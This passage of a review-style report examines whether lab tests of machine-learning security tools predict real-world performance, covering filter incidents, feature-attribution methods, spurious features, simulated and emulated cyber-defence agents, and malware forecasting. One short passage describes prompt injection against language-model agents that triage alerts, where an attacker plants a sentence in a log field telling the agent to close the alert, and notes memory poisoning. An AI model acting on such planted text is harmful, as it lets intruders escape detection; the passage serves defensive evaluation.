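Changes to filtering rules can also cause such failures. In February 2026 Exchange Online quarantined genuine mail because a new rule for detecting malicious links was too aggressive, as Geo News' *Microsoft's email security update sparks global communication issues* reports. In November 2026 a change to spam rules made Outlook.com reject genuine messages, and Microsoft fixed the fault on 9 November, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、Outlook.com宛てメールが届かない不具合を修正 迷惑メール判定の誤りが原因* (2026). Recipients couldn't recover these messages from a spam folder because the server had returned them to the senders, as Windows Central's *That missing Outlook email may never have arrived*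 explains. In its published explanations of both incidents, Microsoft refers to rules and doesn't mention a learned model.

The filters' test scores could have been accurate despite these incidents. Suppose a filter handles 10 million genuine messages a day and wrongly blocks 0.1% of them. For 50 hours it also blocks every message that links to one particular company, which adds 0.05 percentage points to that rate. Over a 30-day month, the average false-positive rate rises only from 0.1% to about 0.103%. A forecast of 0.1% would look very accurate, even though that company's customers received none of its messages for two days.

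The reports are also a biased sample, because they cover only false alarms that annoyed many people at once. Without the number of messages affected, nobody outside Microsoft can calculate an error rate.

### A trial that could settle the question

Kaya and colleagues recommend testing a security product from end to end, with each layer receiving only the files that earlier layers couldn't classify. As a partial substitute, they offer to run other researchers' trained detectors on the endpoint traces. This gives people without such data a harder test, but it uses the same programs from 2018, and developers who submitted many versions could gradually tune their detectors to it.

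To find out whether test results predict performance in the field, a company would have to publish a forecast before the field trial. It might predict that its behavioural layer will catch 60% to 70% of the malware that reaches it over the next three months, with a false-positive rate below 1%. The company would also specify the product version and how it will decide afterwards which files were malicious. The detector would then score files not yet classified as safe or malicious on customers' computers, without acting on them, so that it didn't interrupt the behaviour under study. Independent analysts would label a random sample of these files, including ones that raised no alarm.

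This would be laborious but feasible. Measuring a true-positive rate to within about five percentage points takes up to 385 malicious files. If 3.5% of undecided files were malicious, as in the endpoint study, analysts would need to label about 11,000 files to find that many. At 80 files a day, the figure Barbero and colleagues give, that would take about 20 weeks. If the analysts relied on VirusTotal instead, they might have to wait a year for the labels to stop changing.

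One accurate forecast could be luck, so the trial would need to cover several products and periods. If forecasts based on good tests usually came within a few points of the results, the case for better testing would be much stronger. If they often missed by 20 points or more, even with recent endpoint data, buyers would have good reason to rely on monitoring and limits instead. The trial should also report results separately for important groups of customers and software, since an accurate average could hide another failure like the one with Adobe's mail.

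## Whether explanations reveal why a model failed

Developers who learn that a detector does badly in the field must find out why before they can repair it. The cause may be a spurious feature, like the browser file that correlated with malware in one of Kaya and colleagues' sandboxes. Supporters of better testing hope to catch such faults before release by examining how a model reaches its decisions. Those who blame failures on interactions doubt that anyone can trace a failure in a model with hundreds of interacting variables to a cause a person would understand.

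Local explanation methods describe one decision, while global methods describe how a model behaves across a whole dataset.

### Dividing the credit for one decision

Local attribution estimates how much each feature of an input moved the model's score for that input. A popular version, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from the study of how to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. If a detector receives a file's features one at a time, the amount each feature moves the score can depend on the order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it causes over every possible order.

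Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.9 to a file with a home-made certificate ($C$) and a malformed header ($H$), and would give 0.1 to the same file with neither. Two features can come in only two orders, so the certificate's Shapley value is

$$\phi_C=\tfrac12\,[v(C)-v(\varnothing)]+\tfrac12\,[v(C,H)-v(H)]$$

where $v$ is the score when the file has only the listed features. Three very different detectors fit this description.

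| How the detector uses the features | Neither | Certificate only | Header only | Both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Adds them up | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Needs either one | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

If the detector needs both features, the certificate adds nothing when it comes first and 0.8 when it comes second, so it averages 0.4, as does the header. The other two detectors produce the same explanation because the method divides the joint effect equally and does not show how the features interact.

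The difference matters when somebody tries to fix a false alarm. Suppose the file is a harmless in-house tool, and its owner replaces the home-made certificate with a proper one. The score will fall to 0.1 if the detector needs both features, fall to 0.5 if it adds them up, and stay at 0.9 if either feature is enough.

An analyst could tell the detectors apart by looking at more files. In a file with a home-made certificate and a sound header, the certificate's value would be 0, 0.4 or 0.8, depending on the detector. But a large detector has millions of pairs of features, and the data may not include a file that has one of the relevant features without the other.

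Exact Shapley values also require a score for every combination of features, so SHAP has to approximate them. Another common method, LIME, fits a linear model to the detector's scores for inputs close to the one under study. A linear model has no interaction terms, so LIME can miss interactions between features too.

### Imitating a detector with a small tree

A global method can replace the whole model with a readable one. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presented Trustee, which trains a decision tree to imitate a detector.

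Trustee first records the detector's verdicts on a large set of inputs. It trains a decision tree on part of a random sample, tests it on the rest, and adds the inputs where the tree and the detector disagreed to the pool for the next round. With the suggested settings, it does this 50 times, keeps the tree that best matches the detector, and prunes it to the ten branches that handle the most inputs. It then repeats the whole process ten times and chooses the tree that agrees most often with the others. Fidelity measures how closely a tree matches the detector. For classifiers, it is the F1 score with the detector's verdicts treated as correct.

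Pruning makes trees much easier to read. One tree in the study had 899 nodes before pruning, too many for anyone to follow.

Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to published models whose results they could reproduce. One was a neural network that used the first 784 bytes of a recording to tell whether traffic came from a virtual private network (VPN). A decision tree that used only three of those bytes matched all of the network's classifications on the test data. From the tree, an expert could see that the recordings of ordinary traffic contained a header that about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked, so the same byte position held different information in the two classes. Byte 49, for example, was a protocol number in most VPN recordings and part of a hardware address in the others.

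The researchers then changed the three bytes in the VPN recordings to resemble ordinary traffic. If the network had worked like the tree, it would have misclassified every recording. Its F1 score stayed at 0.955 because it could rely on other bytes that showed the same difference. The score fell to 0.40 only when the researchers altered the first 128 bytes, about a sixth of the input. The tree had helped them find a real fault, but the fault involved far more bytes than the tree indicated.

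Another case was a random forest trained to recognise 13 attacks in CIC-IDS-2017, a widely used dataset. One of the attacks, Heartbleed, makes a server send back data from its memory. The tree separated Heartbleed from everything else by the size of the server's largest packet, which seems a sensible sign of a leak. When the researchers removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets separated the attack almost as well. They found that the recorded attacks had never closed the connection between messages, which made this time unusually long.

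Researchers generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that closed the connection after each leak, and the random forest recognised none of them. The first decision tree used to explain the forest, taken literally, implied that it would catch them all, since the packets were as large as before. Removing the top feature and examining the model again provided the useful clue to this failure.

The explanation was a better guide to Kitsune, the detector whose performance Arp and colleagues had matched by simply counting packets. The tree's main splits were based on packet volume. When Jacobs and colleagues spaced out the attack's packets, Kitsune's anomaly scores fell into the range for harmless traffic, as expected from the tree.

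All three cases needed an expert who knew what the features meant. A tree with few features may indicate a spurious feature or a problem easy enough to solve without machine learning. Jacobs and colleagues stress that finding such a fault shows that a model is untrustworthy, but a model isn't shown to be sound just because no fault was found.

Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues reported in a 2025 editorial, *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, that none of nine models from eight reproducible networking papers was credible. The editorial was not peer reviewed, its writers include Trustee's developers, and they found the papers through an informal search for models with nearly perfect scores. Because every model failed, the result does not show how often an expert using a Trustee tree would wrongly reject a sound model.

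### From an explanation to better data

Finding a spurious feature is more useful if developers can then remove it. Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues (*In Search of netUnicorn*, 2023) combined Trustee with netUnicorn, a system that lets researchers change a data-collection experiment with a few lines of code. They trained four types of model on traffic from a university network to detect attempts to guess a website's password, then tested them on traffic from several cloud services.

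All four models had perfect F1 scores on the training data but only 0.56 to 0.66 on the cloud traffic. The trees showed that the models relied almost entirely on time to live (TTL), a counter in each packet that goes down by one at every router. Almost all the computers that produced harmless traffic had the same TTL, because the university's network had a flat structure. The models therefore flagged harmless traffic from other networks, where the TTL was different.

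Beltiukov and colleagues collected new data from a wider mix of computers, but the test scores rose only to between 0.61 and 0.78. The new trees relied on how much data the server was willing to accept at the start of a connection. That amount should be only weakly related to an attack, and the researchers judged it a spurious feature partly because the models still did badly on the cloud traffic. They then changed the attack software to open a new connection for each guess, added more varied harmless traffic, and retrained the models. The test scores rose to between 0.92 and 0.95, and the trees showed no obvious spurious feature.

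Collecting more data without using the explanations never raised a test score above 0.82. Deleting the suspicious features gave mixed results across models, with scores from 0.55 to 0.91. These results are good evidence that the explanations helped, but the last round changed both the attack and the harmless traffic, so removing the spurious feature may not account for all the improvement.

When Beltiukov and colleagues carried out the same kind of attack with a different password-guessing program, the average score of the models that seemed free of spurious features dropped to about 0.85. Training on attacks from both programs raised it to about 0.93. The trees had not shown this weakness, and the researchers say they can't guarantee that no other biases remain.

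### Removing features from detectors for connected devices

Researchers can also look for spurious features without an explanation method, by removing groups of features and retraining the model. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, September 2026) did this with 3.6 million records of traffic from a test network of internet-connected devices such as sensors. Roy and Minu trained four types of model on four sets of features, and never split a recording session between the training and test data. The table gives results for LightGBM, which builds a series of decision trees. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for attacks and harmless traffic.

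| Features | Number | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, application details, ports and device addresses | 75 | 88.4% |
| The same without device addresses | 69 | 88.1% |
| Behaviour only, such as packet sizes and timing | 55 | 92.6% |
| Behaviour and the date and time | 61 | 99.3% |

The detector with the best test score was the least useful because it relied on dates. The dataset's makers had recorded each type of attack in a separate period, so the date helped to identify attacks in the dataset. A developer who chose features by test score would have kept the dates, although they would not help the detector recognise future attacks.

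Removing the device addresses hardly changed the overall score, although they had looked just as suspicious because one machine launched 99.5% of the attack flows in six of the seven categories. Removing the ports and application details as well raised the score by about four points, but this is weak evidence of an improvement because the results varied by six to eight points across only three random splits.

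In DNS beaconing, an infected device contacts its controller through a series of ordinary-looking requests for internet addresses. Three of the four model types caught 27.8% of these flows when given all 75 features but none when given only behavioural features, a drop that wasn't visible in the overall score. Roy and Minu conclude that the models had memorised the attacker's address. That is plausible, but the behaviour-only test also removed the ports and application details, so it doesn't show that the missing address caused the drop. A separate result for beaconing with only the addresses removed would have tested this.

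How much a model relied on a spurious feature also depended on the type of model. In ARP spoofing, an attacker on a local network diverts other devices' traffic through their own machine. Adding the date and time as features raised the share of ARP spoofing flows that LightGBM caught from 35.7% to 99.5%. A random forest reached only 47.6%, and a linear model didn't improve. An audit of one model is therefore a poor guide to another, even with the same data.

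Removing features and retraining shows whether a model can perform well without them, not which features the original model used. In one of Jacobs and colleagues' cases, an intrusion detector with 4,480 features relied heavily on time-to-live (TTL). They removed TTL and other prominent features until only one group of packet settings remained, and the retrained model still scored 0.990, down from 0.999. When many features carry the same accidental information, removing any one of them can make that feature look harmless. Despite its score of 0.999, the original model correctly identified none of 1,344 flows from denial-of-service attempts in real traffic from a university.

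### Comparing explanations with known behaviour

For malware, an analyst can check whether the features behind a verdict match what the file does. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) proposes an automatic version of this check. For each file, the software would take the features that most influenced the score and translate them into techniques from a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. For example, certain imported functions might indicate that a program can record keystrokes. Two people would write the translation rules independently.

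The software would then compare this list with the techniques that a separate analysis tool had found in the file. The consistency score is twice the number of techniques on both lists, divided by the combined length of the two lists. If the explanation's list has three techniques, the tool's list has five, and two techniques appear on both, the score is 4/8, or 0.5. Conformal evaluation would separately flag files on which drift may have made the verdict unreliable.

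Alharbi and Syed plan to test whether wrong verdicts have lower consistency scores than right ones, and to compare the real translation rules with randomly shuffled ones. The paper reports no results. They also caution that agreement would show that an explanation is plausible, not that the verdict is correct.

The check may be least informative about the faults that matter most here, because a spurious feature, such as a file's date, often doesn't describe behaviour. If all of a file's influential features were like this, the software would report that it couldn't interpret the explanation and would give the file no consistency score. Many such files would be a warning sign, so it is important to report how many files the rules cover, as planned.

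### Why explanation methods disagree

If explanations reveal the cause of a decision, different methods should usually point to the same features. *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2024) found that they often don't. Subasi, Cree and colleagues trained linear models, decision trees and small neural networks on two datasets of network attacks, then compared SHAP with permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling one feature's values worsens a model's performance. For the linear models and trees, they also used the models' own importance scores.

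On the dataset recorded on a 5G network, all three explanation methods agreed on the two most important features for the decision trees. On the other dataset, which contains a type of denial-of-service attack, each of the six combinations of method and random seed ranked a different feature first for the trees.

Subasi and colleagues also trained new decision trees on only the three features that an explanation ranked highest. They counted the explanation as transferable if the new tree scored at least 0.95 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Only one of five feature sets passed on the 5G data, and four of 11 passed on the other collection. They concluded that explanations based on feature importance have no tangible use in security practice.

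That conclusion is too strong. The transfer test checks whether three features are enough for another model, but an explanation can correctly list a model's three most important features even if they aren't enough. Explanations that differ between random seeds aren't necessarily wrong either. If underspecification leads two copies of a detector to rely on different features, their correct explanations should differ too.

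The methods also measure different things, as an example from Subasi and colleagues shows. Suppose a model adds 0.9 to the estimated risk of an attack when traffic is above 7 on some scale, and also adds 0.1 times a measure of recent attacks. Traffic is the more important feature if importance means how much a feature can change the result. But if it means the effect of a very small change in a feature, recent attacks matter more, because a small change in traffic has no effect except right at 7. Both rankings are correct, so an analyst has to know which kind of importance a method measures.

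Correlated features cause a more serious problem. If two features carry nearly the same information, shuffling one may barely affect the model's performance because the model can still use the other. Permutation importance may then rank both as unimportant, even if the model would fail without the pair. SHAP can also be wrong, since it too assumes that features are independent. Subasi and colleagues report that strong correlations and changes to the training settings both made explanations less consistent.

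Explanation methods are likely to agree when a model relies almost entirely on one spurious feature, because almost any method would find it. In the netUnicorn experiment, that feature was TTL. LIME and SHAP both ranked it first for all 100 inputs that Beltiukov and colleagues examined, and it was also at the top of the Trustee trees. The methods are more likely to disagree when many combinations of features would work equally well, and explanations are most needed for models of that kind.

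Subasi and colleagues recommend using readable models from the start. Their decision trees scored at least 0.996 on every measure, so neural networks could do little better on these datasets. But readable models can learn spurious features too. One of the two most important features in the 5G data, labelled "sTtl", appears to be the TTL of the sender's packets, the same kind of measurement that misled the detectors in the netUnicorn experiment. Jacobs and colleagues also doubt that readable models are practical for many network problems, because experts often don't know in advance which patterns matter.

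### Planting faults for analysts to find

Measuring how often explanations find the true cause of a failure requires knowing that cause in advance. Researchers have also rarely tested whether explanations help the people who use them. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) reviewed explanation methods in security in *SoK* and found user studies in only 14% of cases. When they worked through an example of searching for spurious features, some explanations helped and others could have misled the developer.

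A better test would plant faults in detectors and count how many the analysts find. Some detectors would rely on a single spurious feature, as the netUnicorn models did. Others would classify malware as benign only when two unrelated features occurred together, or would rely on information that appeared in several correlated features. Before the test, the researchers would change the planted features in some files and check that the verdicts changed too, because a model doesn't always learn a fault planted in its training data.

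Analysts would get a detector, its data and either one explanation method or none, and have two hours to name any fault. The researchers need the group without explanations to tell whether a method helped or the analysts would have found the fault by inspecting the data. Some detectors should have no planted fault, so that the researchers can also count how often analysts report a fault that isn't there.

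The researchers would need about 40 attempts with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that finds half the faults and one that finds 80%. Comparing SHAP, LIME, Trustee, feature removal and no explanation would take about 400 hours of analysts' time for each kind of fault. If analysts found most of the faults involving a single feature but few of those involving a pair, explanations would be worth using before every release, but failing to find a fault would be poor evidence that a detector had no dangerous interactions between features.

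## Whether simulated trials predict autonomous defenders

Unlike a malware detector, which judges each file separately, an autonomous defender changes the network it observes, so one mistake can lead to others. If it wipes a healthy laptop, it gives the attacker time to move elsewhere and may erase records that would have shown where the attacker went. The defender must then make its next decision from a worse position, perhaps one that never came up in training.

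A fixed collection of labelled examples can't test an autonomous defender, because the defender's actions change what happens next. Developers instead run whole attacks in a simulated network, often thousands of times. Those trials are useful to a buyer only if a defender that does well in them also does well on a real network.

### Learning to defend 13 computers

The best-known simulated trials are the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) traces their growth from a single section of a network in the first challenge to a large organisation with several cooperating defenders in the fourth. Researchers have used the second, CAGE 2, most often.

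*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) describes a simulated network of 13 computers, which firewalls divide into user, enterprise and operational sections. The attacker starts in the user section and tries to reach an important server in the operational one. At each step the defender receives 52 bits, four for each computer, describing the computer's state and any sign of the attacker. It then chooses one of 145 actions, most of which apply to a particular computer, such as analysing it, removing a malicious program, restoring it to a clean state or setting up a decoy.

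After each step the simulator gives the defender a reward. A typical scheme might subtract 2 points for a compromised computer and 1 for restoring a computer, and add 0.1 for leaving the network alone. The defender begins by acting more or less at random. The training algorithm then makes an action more likely if it led to a better total than expected, where the total from step $t$ onwards is

$$G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

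Here $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. Bates and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a penalty 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. They trained each CAGE defender for 2.5 million steps, or 25,000 simulated attacks of 100 steps each.

The attacker in these trials follows a script. CAGE 2 has two attackers, B-line and Meander. B-line starts with partial information about the layout and takes the shortest route to the server, while Meander explores each section before moving to the next.

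### Similar averages, different risks

Bates and colleagues studied how the choice of reward affects the trained defender. They compared elaborate rewards, which score many actions and states, with sparse ones, which give points in only a few situations. They also varied network size, the training algorithm, and whether the attacker or the defender moved first. They trained 25 defenders for each setup and tested each on 1,000 simulated attacks.

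For a fair comparison, the researchers counted compromised computers during each step as well as at its end. Otherwise they would have missed any computer that the attacker took over and the defender restored within the same step. The table compares the standard CAGE reward with a sparse reward that gives a point only when no computer is compromised and the attacker is still in the user section.

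| Average result in CAGE 2 | Sparse reward | Standard reward |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised computers per step | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| The same in the worst 5% of attacks | 3.11 | 2.02 |
| Privileged access to enterprise computers, per attack | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Disruptions of the operational server, per attack | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Computers restored, per attack | 66 | 86 |

The averages in the first row are close, but the defenders behaved differently. Those trained on the sparse reward mostly confined the attacker to the user computers, but they let it disrupt the operational server about nine times as often as the others did, and their worst results were worse. Which defender is safer depends on whether the owner cares more about the enterprise computers or the server.

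Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards partly because they found them less risky. This reason is convincing for Yawning Titan, the simpler simulator in the study, where the best sparse reward left an average of 2.0 computers compromised and the most elaborate reward left 6.2. It is less convincing for CAGE, where the sparse reward also had the worse tail of outcomes with a second training algorithm. Few offices would tolerate even the defender that restored computers less often, because it still did so in two steps out of three.

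The order of moves also mattered. In a Yawning Titan network of 50 computers, one sparse reward produced the best possible defender in all 25 runs when the attacker always moved first, with an average of 0.90 computers compromised. When the order varied at random, the best run averaged 0.94 compromised computers, but the mean across all 25 runs was 18.04. A developer who trained only once could have got a defender far worse than the best one and blamed the method.

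### A slower attacker and a reordered list

*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) tested whether CAGE 2 defenders could cope with small changes without retraining. One defender, a leading contest entry from Cardiff, had learned a separate strategy for each of the two scripted attackers and used a hand-written rule to choose between them.

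The researchers slowed the attackers by giving them a 50% chance of doing nothing at each turn. In the worst case, the Cardiff entry's score then fell by 1,982%, making its penalty about 21 times as large, even though slower attackers should have been easier to defend against. The entry had misidentified the slowed Meander attacker as B-line and used the wrong strategy.

King and colleagues also found a serious weakness in one of their own designs, which reads the computers in a fixed order. It scored −57 in the ordinary contest. When they shuffled the order in which the simulator listed the computers, without changing the danger to the network, the score fell to −1,951, close to the −1,999 that results from taking random actions.

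Many defenders can't run on a network of a different size because they expect a fixed number of inputs. Dudman (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, and King and colleagues avoid this with models that treat the network as a graph of connected computers. In King and colleagues' tests, shuffling the list changed these models' scores by less than 2%, and adding or removing one computer usually had little effect, but adding eight user computers made the network much harder for the models to defend.

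This flexibility slightly lowered the graph-based models' scores in the unchanged contest. The better of them scored −60, compared with −55 for the Cardiff entry, so a buyer who looked only at the contest score would have picked the more fragile defender. In CAGE 4, where the size of the network changes from one attack to the next, King and colleagues' entry came fifth, the highest place for an entry that didn't rely on hand-written rules.

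Moving an agent from one simulator to another can also lower its performance. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) tested this in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, using automated attackers instead of defenders. The attackers won 60.5% of the time in the simulator where they had trained and 45.2% in another, although they kept their full performance where the two simulators closely matched.

### What simulators leave out

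Twenty-five specialists from universities, companies and governments met online in November 2025 to discuss the faults of these simulators. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) sets out their conclusions, which rest more on experience than on measurement.

Many simulators model attackers and users unrealistically. Defenders trained against attackers who follow a fixed script fail against other attackers. Without realistic users, a defender can learn to stop attacks in ways that would disrupt ordinary work, because that disruption doesn't show up in the simulation.

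Most simulators also treat time unrealistically. The attacker and defender take turns, and every action takes one step. On a real network, they act at once, and a scan may take seconds while restoring a server takes much longer. A simulated attack also ends after a set number of steps, whereas a real intruder may wait inside a network for months. Training on short attacks doesn't reward a defender for looking for intruders who wait that long.

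Some simulators also give the defender information that no monitoring tool could establish with certainty, such as whether a computer is compromised. Others give it less than a human analyst would have. The available actions can be unrealistic too. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) notes that CAGE 2 lacks some actions available to human defenders.

Despite these faults, developers can't easily do without simulation. A defender that made one decision every 30 seconds would need almost two years to make 2 million decisions on a real network, and its early mistakes would harm real users. Simulation also lets researchers repeat an attack exactly while changing one variable, which is how Bates and colleagues discovered that the order of moves had an effect. But they found this only because they thought to vary the order, and more trials with the attacker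 always moving first would not have revealed the problem.

### From a simulator to 37 virtual machines

Emulation, a middle option, runs real operating systems and network software on virtual machines. It is slower than simulation, but developers don't have to write rules for how each computer reacts to a command.

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained defenders in a simulator and then ran them on an emulated network of 37 machines. An automated attacker had two hours to break in. Every 30 seconds, the defender could shut down a machine, block its traffic to other parts of the network, or wait. The defender was penalised for each machine the attacker controlled and each one it had shut down or blocked itself, with larger penalties for more important machines.

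The researchers tested two learned defenders, a simple rule that acted on every alert, and five people with experience of analysing logs. For one of the learned defenders, the simulator included false alerts and missed alerts, each at a rate of 1%. The table gives average costs when simulated employees were using the network, so lower is better. The direct attacker ignored machines off its fastest route, while the exploring attacker chose targets more randomly.

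| Defender | Exploring attacker | Direct attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Simple rule | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Learned without simulated alert errors | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Learned with simulated alert errors | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 |

Against the direct attacker, doing nothing led to less overall harm than using any of the automated defenders. They limited the break-in, but they shut down or blocked so many machines that the disruption did more harm than the attack. Based on these averages, even the better learned defender would not be worth using unless damage by the attacker counted about 3.4 times as much. The human defenders did by far the best against the exploring attacker, mainly because they recognised false alerts, but only two of them faced it.

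Nyberg and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can beat a hand-written rule, but that their approach is still far from practical. Only the defender trained with alert errors beat the rule. The other learned defender did worse than the rule against both attackers, with or without employees on the network. Including alert errors in the simulator cut the learned defender's cost by 40% against one attacker and 56% against the other. This supports the critics, since leaving out false alerts made the defender much worse, but it also shows that a better simulator can produce a better defender.

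The experiment also contains a likely example of compounding errors. Against the direct attacker, the simple rule and the first learned defender spent more on needless actions when employees were present, and the attacker did more damage. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that the attacker had more time to act while the defenders dealt with false alerts.

Changing the layout had less effect. Removing some machines at random before each attack made no significant difference to any defender. Like King and colleagues' models, the learned defenders used a graph of the network instead of a fixed list. But this was a mild test, because the removed machines were not on the direct attacker's route.

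### Replaying the same attack

Emulation can also test a defence before anyone installs it. In *COHORT*, Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026) used language models to propose defences, then replayed the original attack to see whether each one worked. The emulated networks ran the actual software of commercial firewalls and routers.

In each trial, a scripted attack runs once on the unprotected network, and the software records which steps succeed. One language-model agent reads the record and proposes a defence. Another turns the proposal into commands for the devices, and a third reviews the commands and can ask for changes. The same attack then runs again. If $A$ is the share of the attack's steps that succeed, the effect of the defence is

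$$\mathrm{ME}=A_{\text{before}}-A_{\text{after}}$$

If eight of ten attack steps succeeded before the defence and five succeeded after it, the effect is 0.3. A defence passes if its effect is above zero and the attacked computer can still reach a website and another computer on the local network.

Of 583 defences the three agents produced, 46.7% passed. When a single agent did all three jobs with the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, only 10.7% passed. Replay was especially useful for finding defences that looked right but did nothing. Only 5.8% of the 139 proposals to filter traffic at network devices passed. The others often failed because a rule was in the wrong place or came after another rule that already allowed the traffic. A simulator that treated "block this traffic" as a single action that always worked would have missed these failures.

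An important weakness of replay is that the attacker never adapts. If a defence disables one program that the script uses, the replayed attack fails at that step, but a real attacker might switch to another program. The agent that proposes a defence also reads a record of the attack that will later be used to test that defence, so it can fit the defence to the attack. The two connection checks would still pass if a defence broke the payroll system. Frydman and colleagues limit their claims to scripted attackers and leave the decision to install a defence to engineers.

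### Language models that investigate alerts

Language-model agents that investigate alerts have two further sources of variation. First, the same agent can give different answers to the same alert, because a language model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones. A small difference early on can lead the agent to search for a different user or time period, find different records, and reach the opposite verdict.

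An average score can hide whether an agent misses the same alerts every time. Suppose an agent gets 80% of attack alerts right. It might always catch the same 80% and always miss the rest, or it might have an 80% chance of catching each one. Taking a majority vote over five independent runs would raise the score to 94% in the second case but leave it at 80% in the first. In the second case, each alert also has a 20% chance of being dismissed, so an attacker who tries the same thing ten times has an 89% chance of getting past the agent at least once.

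Scores on these tasks should therefore come from repeated runs. A miss rate alone, such as those Tsegai and colleagues reported, doesn't show a buyer which kind of error an agent makes. Frydman and colleagues ran each combination of attack and network five times. Because the replayed attack was always the same, they attribute differences between repetitions to the model's random choices. Their three-agent system found at least one working defence in 98% of runs, with up to ten attempts per run. The system could tolerate many failed attempts because replaying the attack showed which defences worked. An agent that investigates alerts has no such check, since nobody yet knows the right verdict.

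The other source of variation is text written by the attacker. A log of failed logins may include whatever the visitor typed as a user name, and a web server's log may include text sent by the visitor's software. An attacker could use these fields to plant a sentence saying that the activity is an approved test and the alert should be closed. A conventional detector might record only the field's length, but a language model reads the planted sentence along with its genuine instructions and may act on it.

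If the agent keeps notes for later investigations, the planted text could affect those investigations too. Lazer and colleagues include this kind of memory poisoning among the risks of AI agents in security. A useful benchmark would present each alert several times both with and without the planted text. Otherwise a tester could mistake ordinary variation between runs for a successful attack, or the reverse.

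### One defender in three places

The most direct way to find out how far simulated trials can be trusted is to test the same defender in a simulator, on an emulated copy of a network, and on the live network. The developers would fix its design and training beforehand, use the same attacks and penalties in all three tests, and publish the simulated scores as forecasts of the other results. Hicks and colleagues mention a British programme that, after considerable engineering work, had some success moving a defender from a simulator to a system of virtual machines and hardware. A trial that compared the defender's scores in both settings would measure that success.

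The live part would have to be small. A hired team could attack one section of a company's network while the defender worked under strict limits on what it could isolate. Letting the defender only recommend actions would be safer, and enough to measure how often it reacts to false alerts. But its recommendations wouldn't change the network, so the trial wouldn't show the compounding errors that make these systems hard to predict.

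The number of trials needed depends on how much the results vary. The costs of Nyberg and colleagues' better learned defender had a standard deviation of about 4,700 against the exploring attacker. Estimating its average cost to within 1,000 points would take about 87 attacks of two hours each, or just over a week of continuous running. That is practical on an emulated network but demanding on a live one.

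Including several defenders would help, because simulation might rank them correctly even if it got the amount of harm wrong. Developers could then use a simulator to choose between designs and an emulated network to estimate the harm. If the rankings also changed between the two, just as rankings changed when King and colleagues slowed down the attacker, a high simulated score would be a poor reason to buy a defender.

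## Whether coming attacks can be forecast

A simulated trial uses attackers chosen in advance, so a good score means less if next year's attackers behave differently. Forecasting attacks can mean predicting how malware will change and how much a detector's performance will drop as a result, which known software flaws attackers will use, or what attackers will become able to do. Success at one is little evidence of success at the others.

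### Training on predicted malware

Developers usually retrain a detector after malware has changed. In *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions*, Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues (2024) tested whether developers could prepare a detector for future malware by adding predicted malware to its training data. The researchers, mostly from the antivirus company Avast, did most of the work in 2022.

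They gave several reasons to think that concept drift is partly predictable. A malware family that is spreading fast this week will probably still be spreading next week, which they call inertia. Malware writers also copy each other, so a new form of encryption in one family is likely to turn up in others. And writers lose money when their malware is caught, which gives them a strong motive to make small, easy changes so that it no longer matches the patterns antivirus products look for.

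The researchers predicted new malware in two ways. In adversarial training, they changed the features of malicious files just enough to evade the current detector, then trained on the results. They also used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network generates examples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The GANs learned how each family's features had changed from one period to the next, and the researchers applied those changes to their training files. They also applied one family's changes to other families, to imitate copying between them.

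The baseline for these methods was regular retraining, since a company would do that anyway. Another detector was trained on real files from the test period, which wouldn't be available in practice, to show roughly how much a perfect forecast could add. The table gives the average change in the true-positive rate, in percentage points, at a false-positive rate of about 1%.

| Added to the training data | Public EMBER files, 2018 | Avast's own files, 2019 |
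|---|---|---|
| Malware altered to fool the current detector | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Malware predicted by GANs | +1.3 | +3.2 |
| Real malware from the test period | +5.9 | +7.0 |

The GANs achieved 22% of the possible gain on one collection and 46% on the other. Their largest gain was 13 points, in one week of the Avast data. Adversarial training hardly helped, which suggests that past changes in malware were a better guide to future attacks than a calculation of what would fool the current detector.

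These modest gains are probably larger than a developer would get in practice. The test covered only the 21 families in each collection that had changed most, and the researchers chose them by comparing the training files with the later test files, a comparison a developer couldn't make in advance. In the last week of the Avast test, the GAN-trained detector also had three times the false-positive rate of the ordinary one.

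Training on predicted malware might slow a detector's decline, but it doesn't help a company predict when the decline will come. In a separate test on the Avast files, detectors trained in July and early August caught only 60% to 75% of malware in some weeks of October. In one week at the end of November, even old detectors caught more than 80%, so a forecast that extended the autumn trend would have been too pessimistic. Kalný and colleagues' best measure of drift tracked the next period's loss of accuracy, but it needed fresh labels each time.

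### Which known flaws attackers will use

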